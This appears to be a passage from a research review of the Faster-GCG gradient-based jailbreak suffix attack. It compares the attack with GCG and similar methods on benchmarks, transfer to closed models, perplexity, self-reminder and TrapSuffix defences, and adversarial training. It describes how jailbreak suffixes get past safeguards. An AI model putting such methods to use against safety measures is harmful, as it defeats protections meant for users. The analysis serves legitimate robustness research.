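Faster-GCG did worse than GCG on all five models. On average, it came just behind LLS (10.51), a 2023 method that uses no gradients, and just ahead of GBDA (11.01), one of the continuous methods that failed on every string in Zou and colleagues' tests. Probe sampling (4.10), TAO-Attack and Jia and colleagues' I-GCG (3.88) all did better than GCG. *Claudini* lists Jia and colleagues' method as MC-GCG and uses the name I-GCG for a different attack.

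The size of these losses suggests that they are averages per target token. If so, a model that gave every token in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would score about 10.4. Faster-GCG's 12.38 would then mean that the target was still less likely after the search than under uniform random guessing. GCG's 4.15 would correspond to a typical probability of about 1.6% per token, so GCG made real progress but was usually far from making the model produce the whole target.

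The researchers warn that a poorly ranked method isn't necessarily weak, because it may depend on features that help only with jailbreaks, such as a judge's feedback or special weight on the first word of the reply. That explanation doesn't fit Faster-GCG very well, because *Claudini* lists it as having no safety-specific components and Faster-GCG's developers present it as a general improvement to the search.

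A better defence is that the benchmark probably tested the 2024 algorithm, since *Claudini* cites that version. The result therefore counts against the 2024 algorithm as a general search method but is weak evidence about the 2026 one, which samples candidates differently.

It is unclear why Faster-GCG did so badly. One possible cause is the weight on its distance penalty. The right weight depends on the length of the gradient, which changes with the model and with how the loss is calculated. For example, averaging the loss over ten target tokens instead of summing it makes the gradient ten times shorter, so a weight that worked well before could become far too large. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because Faster-GCG also did badly on Llama-2-7B, which belongs to the model family on which Li and colleagues had found that a weight of 4 worked best.

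The Carlini–Wagner loss is another possible explanation, because it differs from the loss the benchmark scores. GCG++, which originally used this loss too, scored 6.83, also worse than GCG. But *Claudini*'s general description is that every method minimises the ordinary loss, which would rule out this explanation if it applied to both methods. The reimplementation could also contain a mistake. Nobody has published a test of any of these explanations.

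The researchers automatically tuned 25 of the methods on this benchmark, with 100 trials each. Tuning cut GCG's average loss by 26%, from 4.43 with default settings to 3.26. The attacks that the AI agents wrote still beat all the published methods, including the tuned ones. The researchers report no tuned result for Faster-GCG. In the 2026 version of *Faster-GCG*, the new search lowers the average loss on the five models by about 15% relative to GCG. The tasks are too different to compare the two percentages directly, but some of Faster-GCG's advantage might disappear against a well-tuned GCG.

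## Does it work on closed or defended models, and what does that mean for robustness?

Suffixes from Faster-GCG sometimes work on closed models, at rates slightly above GCG's. On Llama-2-7B, three simple defences cut its success rate by between about half and five-sixths, though nobody has reported redesigning the attack to get past them.

### Transfer to closed models

Both versions of *Faster-GCG* include a transfer test, in which Li and colleagues optimised suffixes on an open model and sent them unchanged to closed ones.

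| Closed model | Version and source model | GCG | Faster-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2024, Vicuna-13B | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 2024, Vicuna-13B | 6% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026, Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2026, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2026, Qwen3.5-4B | 16.0% | 21.5% |

The 2024 figures use GCG's original budget. With a tenth of that budget, Faster-GCG scored 41% on GPT-3.5 and 7% on GPT-4. The 2026 figures are average harmfulness scores, so 0.6% on GPT-5-mini amounts to less than one fully harmful reply in 100 requests.

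Li and colleagues conclude that better optimisation also improves transfer, and in 2024 they suggested that the lower loss was the reason, but the evidence is weak. Each gap between the attacks in 2024 is three requests out of 100. Even if Faster-GCG succeeded on every request that GCG did, plus three more, two equally good attacks would produce a split that one-sided one time in four. The 5.5-point gap on Claude Sonnet 4 is about one standard error if the two scores are independent. The real error is probably smaller because both attacks used the same requests, but how much smaller is unknown.

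Faster-GCG leads in all five rows, but this is weak evidence in its favor because the rows rest on only two sets of suffixes per method, and one lucky set could raise several rows together. The 2024 run that gave Faster-GCG a tenth of the budget also fits the claim poorly. In that run, Faster-GCG succeeded on eight more requests than GCG on Vicuna-13B itself, but on one fewer on GPT-3.5.

Neither version reports how often the closed models comply with the same requests without a suffix, and that baseline can be high. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that the open chat model Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of their AdvBench requests with nothing added. Vicuna-7B did so for 8% of those requests and 35% of another set. They therefore subtract this baseline from every result. If the 2026 transfer test kept the best of ten suffixes,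 as the paper's main tests do, the fair baseline would be the best of ten attempts without a suffix.

### Does a lower loss help a suffix transfer?

Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline late in optimisation, which is evidence against a simple link between transfer and loss. Their main results still led people to believe that GCG suffixes transfer widely. Meade and colleagues tested this by optimising suffixes on three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, three times each, and trying them on 13 open models.

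The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but on average had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one of the Starling models. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't transfer even to Llama-2-13B-Chat. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 and found little transfer to GPT-4, which matches the pattern in the 2024 version of *Faster-GCG*. The journal version of their study, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), keeps the finding but states it more softly, calling the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

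What makes one suffix transfer better than another? Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG 100 times on each JBB-Behaviors request, giving 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They then looked at each model's refusal direction **v**, which is its average internal activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. If **a** is the activation for a request alone and **a**′ the activation once the suffix is added, the suffix's push away from refusal is

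$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{v} \rangle$$

This push was the strongest predictor of success on other requests for three of the four models. With the other predictors at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one did little to predict success.

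Ball and colleagues did not test whether the loss predicts transfer, so it may still do so to some extent. But when they added a small reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2-1B, the average success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. The ordinary loss is therefore probably not the best guide to transfer, even between requests on a single model. A suffix could make "Sure, here is" very likely by exploiting a quirk of the source model, and a search that reaches a lower loss might exploit such quirks more.

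Some transfer between requests on the same model seems normal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimised for a single request on Gemma-2-2B, and reports that most also work on other requests. The threshold was low, since a suffix had to work on only 2% of the instructions tested.

For transfer, the source model seems to matter more than the choice between GCG and Faster-GCG. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred much better from Llama-3.2-1B to the less strongly aligned Qwen-2.5-3B than in the other direction. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used an attack designed for transfer, and its success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash was 22% from Qwen-2.5-7B, 20% from Llama-3-8B and 1% from Vicuna-13B. With Vicuna-13B as the source, it also reached only 2% on GPT-3.5, where the 2024 version of *Faster-GCG*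 reports 42% for GCG. The two papers used different attacks and judges, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 between the two tests.

That last possibility is a problem with closed targets in general. Meade and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their main analysis because the developer may have patched the models or added filters. The near-zero score on GPT-5-mini could be due to a robust model, an effective filter or a poor choice of source model.

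### Three defences on Llama-2-7B

The 2026 version of *Faster-GCG* also tests three defences. A perplexity filter rejects messages that are too improbable according to a language model, which makes it well suited to detecting GCG's suffixes because they are usually gibberish. Self-reminder adds text telling the model to respond responsibly. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds a string of tokens that the defender has optimised to protect the model.

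| Defence (2026 version, Llama-2-7B) | GCG | Faster-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 66.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 22.8% | 26.1% |
| Self-reminder | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| RPO | 31.0% | 34.2% |

Faster-GCG stays ahead of GCG in every row, but each defence removes almost the same share of both attacks' success. The filter removes about 61%, self-reminder about 84% and RPO 47% to 48%. Faster-GCG's suffixes therefore seem no better than GCG's at surviving a defence, and its lead comes from starting at a higher score.

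The filter let through somewhat more than expected, given that a perplexity filter in Du and colleagues' tests cut GCG's success from 28% to 4% on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 71% to 9% on Vicuna-13B. Different thresholds could explain this, since a laxer filter blocks fewer ordinary messages and also fewer attacks. Trying ten suffixes per request would also help the attack, because only one has to get under the threshold. Du and colleagues' filter did nothing against AutoDAN, which produces readable text.

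Li and colleagues remark that an adaptive attack, one redesigned with the defence in mind, may recover the lost performance, but they did not test one. A defence that stops a fixed attack may only have broken an assumption of that attack, which a real adversary would then change. The scores in the table are therefore best read as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve against these defences.

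The 2024 version comes close to the missing experiment for self-reminder, because its search on Llama-2 ran with the default safety prompt. Faster-GCG scored 49% at full budget, far above the 10.6% in the table, while GCG scored 5%. The algorithm, the wording of the prompt and the scoring all differ, so this is only weak evidence. It suggests that the 10.6% is a poor estimate of how well self-reminder would work against an attacker who knew about it. A better search may also matter more when the attacker optimises against the defence directly.

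Another defense is a separate classifier that screens the user's message or the model's reply. Du and colleagues tested several open classifiers against GCG on Vicuna-13B, where the attack succeeded 71% of the time without a defense. Screening the prompt with Meta's Llama Guard reduced the success rate to 25%, and WildGuard and GuardReasoner reduced it to zero. WildGuard added 2.3 seconds per request and GuardReasoner about 10.

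These are strong results against a fixed attack. The attacker optimised each suffix to fool the chat model, not the classifier. This sort of search can also fool classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked language models fine-tuned as classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. On several tasks, GCG changed the classifier's correct answer more than 90% of the time before any defensive training. An attacker on a deployed system usually can't see the classifier's parameters, which makes the task harder, but Du and colleagues' test doesn't measure how much harder.

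### Reasoning mode

Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues attacked Qwen3.5-4B with this mode off and on:

| Attack (2026 version) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 77.9% | 30.5% |
| Faster-GCG | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Faster-GCG++ | 88.7% | 37.4% |

Both columns use the same model weights, so differences in training can't explain the drop. But the target string also changed. With reasoning on, the search aimed for a reply that ends the reasoning immediately and then begins to comply. The final loss was more than twice as high, which suggests that this target was harder to reach. The drop could come from the harder search, the model reconsidering the request when the search failed to cut its reasoning short, or both. An attack aimed at the reasoning itself could give a different result.

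*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that GCG's success rate on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o, was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. The paper attributes the decline to model size, but the three models come from different developers and GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before answering, so size may not be the only cause. The search was limited to 20,000 evaluations, and the 4.0% might rise considerably with a longer one. On requests for harmful code, GCG's success rate against GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3%.

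### What a cheaper attack changes for testing

The clearest benefit of a faster search is that researchers can run better tests. Full-budget GCG takes 49 minutes per run on Llama-2-7B, so generating Ball and colleagues' 10,000 suffixes per model would take 340 days on a single RTX 3090. At seven minutes per run, which GCG with a small batch also achieves, it would take 49 days.

Weak tests can make a model look much safer than it is. Meade and colleagues described models trained on human preferences, including Llama-2, as "extremely hard to jailbreak" even when GCG optimised directly on them, but they required each suffix to work on 25 requests at once. Under that condition, the suffixes raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's harmful response rate by only 4 percentage points on average. With a separate suffix for each request, the GCG-type attacks in the 2026 version of *Faster-GCG* reach success rates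 of up to about 90% on Llama-2-7B. The models and scoring differ, but much of the apparent robustness probably came from the harder task.

Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's compute, both on ordinary models and on models trained to resist the attack. A success rate measured at one compute budget is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with more compute could do. A curve of success rates over several budgets is more informative, and a more efficient search makes it easier to extend.

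### Adversarial training

The 2024 version of *Faster-GCG* suggests using its suffixes for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them. Howe and colleagues tested this kind of training on classifiers, using GCG. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

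Generating attacks for adversarial training takes a good deal of computation, which a faster search could reduce. However, Howe and colleagues note that GCG is less compute-efficient for this purpose than methods that perturb a model's internal activations. Those methods don't search over real tokens, so Faster-GCG may still need more compute than they do.

Training on GCG suffixes helped against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. On the spam task, larger models could also resist strings inserted 90% of the way through the message, but no model size reliably resisted strings placed at the start. Faster-GCG++ puts its string at the start, so training a chat model on Faster-GCG suffixes might leave it open to Faster-GCG++. This needs checking, because Howe and colleagues tested strings at the start only once per model, and on classifiers rather than chat models.

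### Who gains more from a cheaper search?

A faster attack helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can use it for training. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. For a given model size, when the defender's compute doubled, the attacker needed more compute than before, but less than twice as much. The relationship is roughly A = kD<sup>s</sup>, where A is the attacker's compute, D is the defender's, k is a constant and s is less than 1.

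Now suppose a new search does the same job with 1/c of the compute. The attacker's cost falls by a factor of c. If the defender adopts the same search, and if the search accounts for all of the training cost, the same D pays for c times as much training. The attacker's new cost is then

$$A_{\text{new}} = \frac{k\,(cD)^{s}}{c} = c^{\,s-1}A$$

Because the slope s is less than 1, the attacker still needs less compute than before. For example, if the new search takes one-eighth of the compute and s is 0.5 (chosen only for illustration), the attacker needs about 35% of the original compute, compared with 12.5% if the defender did nothing. In practice the defender would gain less, because part of the training compute goes to updating the model. The calculation also assumes that the new search leaves the slope unchanged, which nobody has tested for Faster-GCG.

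Howe and colleagues found that attacking larger models took more compute for a given amount of defensive compute. They think defenders could eventually gain the advantage over attackers if this trend continues as models grow, but they did not find a model size at which defenders already had it. Their scaling results for adversarial training come from classifiers of up to about 12 billion parameters, so applying them to large chat models is a considerable extrapolation.

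Attackers who have a model's weights also benefit from the faster search, but it probably changes little for them, since they can already retrain the model to stop refusing. For attackers without the weights, the low transfer rates are a bigger obstacle than the compute the search needs.

### A defence that disrupts the search

Du and colleagues' TrapSuffix is an alternative to filtering. The defender fine-tunes a small add-on to the model to steer a gradient-guided search toward certain rare tokens. The search should then either settle on a suffix that doesn't produce a harmful answer or succeed with one containing these trap tokens, which the defender can recognise.

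TrapSuffix cut GCG's success rate against Qwen-2.5-7B from 28% to zero, even when the attacker knew every trap token and ran the search for 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 steps. At Du and colleagues' usual 64 candidates per step, 4,000 steps is 256,000 evaluations, the same as GCG's original budget. By contrast, Howe and colleagues saw attack success rise smoothly with more compute.

TrapSuffix also breaks the connection between the loss and harmful answers. The attacker's loss fell further, relative to its starting value, on the defended models than on the undefended ones, yet the attacks on the defended models mostly failed. A search that is better at lowering the loss may therefore gain nothing against this kind of defence.

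The abstract gives an average success rate "below 0.01%", but the results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is about 1%. Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as a failure if the suffix contains trap tokens. Across all the attacks and models, there were 124 actual jailbreaks, and they could trace 109 of them. If each of the 15 combinations of attack and model used all 100 requests, the 124 jailbreaks amount to a rate of about 8%. Tracing an attack may help a company ban an account, but the user has still received the harmful answer.

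Du and colleagues also drew both the training and test requests from JailbreakBench, so the defence may work less well on unfamiliar requests. Their tests of attackers who knew some or all of the trap tokens used only 25 requests, and with no successes in 25, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. Those attackers adapted in fairly mild ways, by avoiding known tokens and searching for longer. An attacker could also change the objective. JSAA, an attack that uses a different kind of search, still had a 5% untraced success rate on the same model.

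Du and colleagues did not test Faster-GCG. It might fall into the traps sooner than GCG because it tries the top-ranked tokens far more often, but its record of tested suffixes might also help it escape them.
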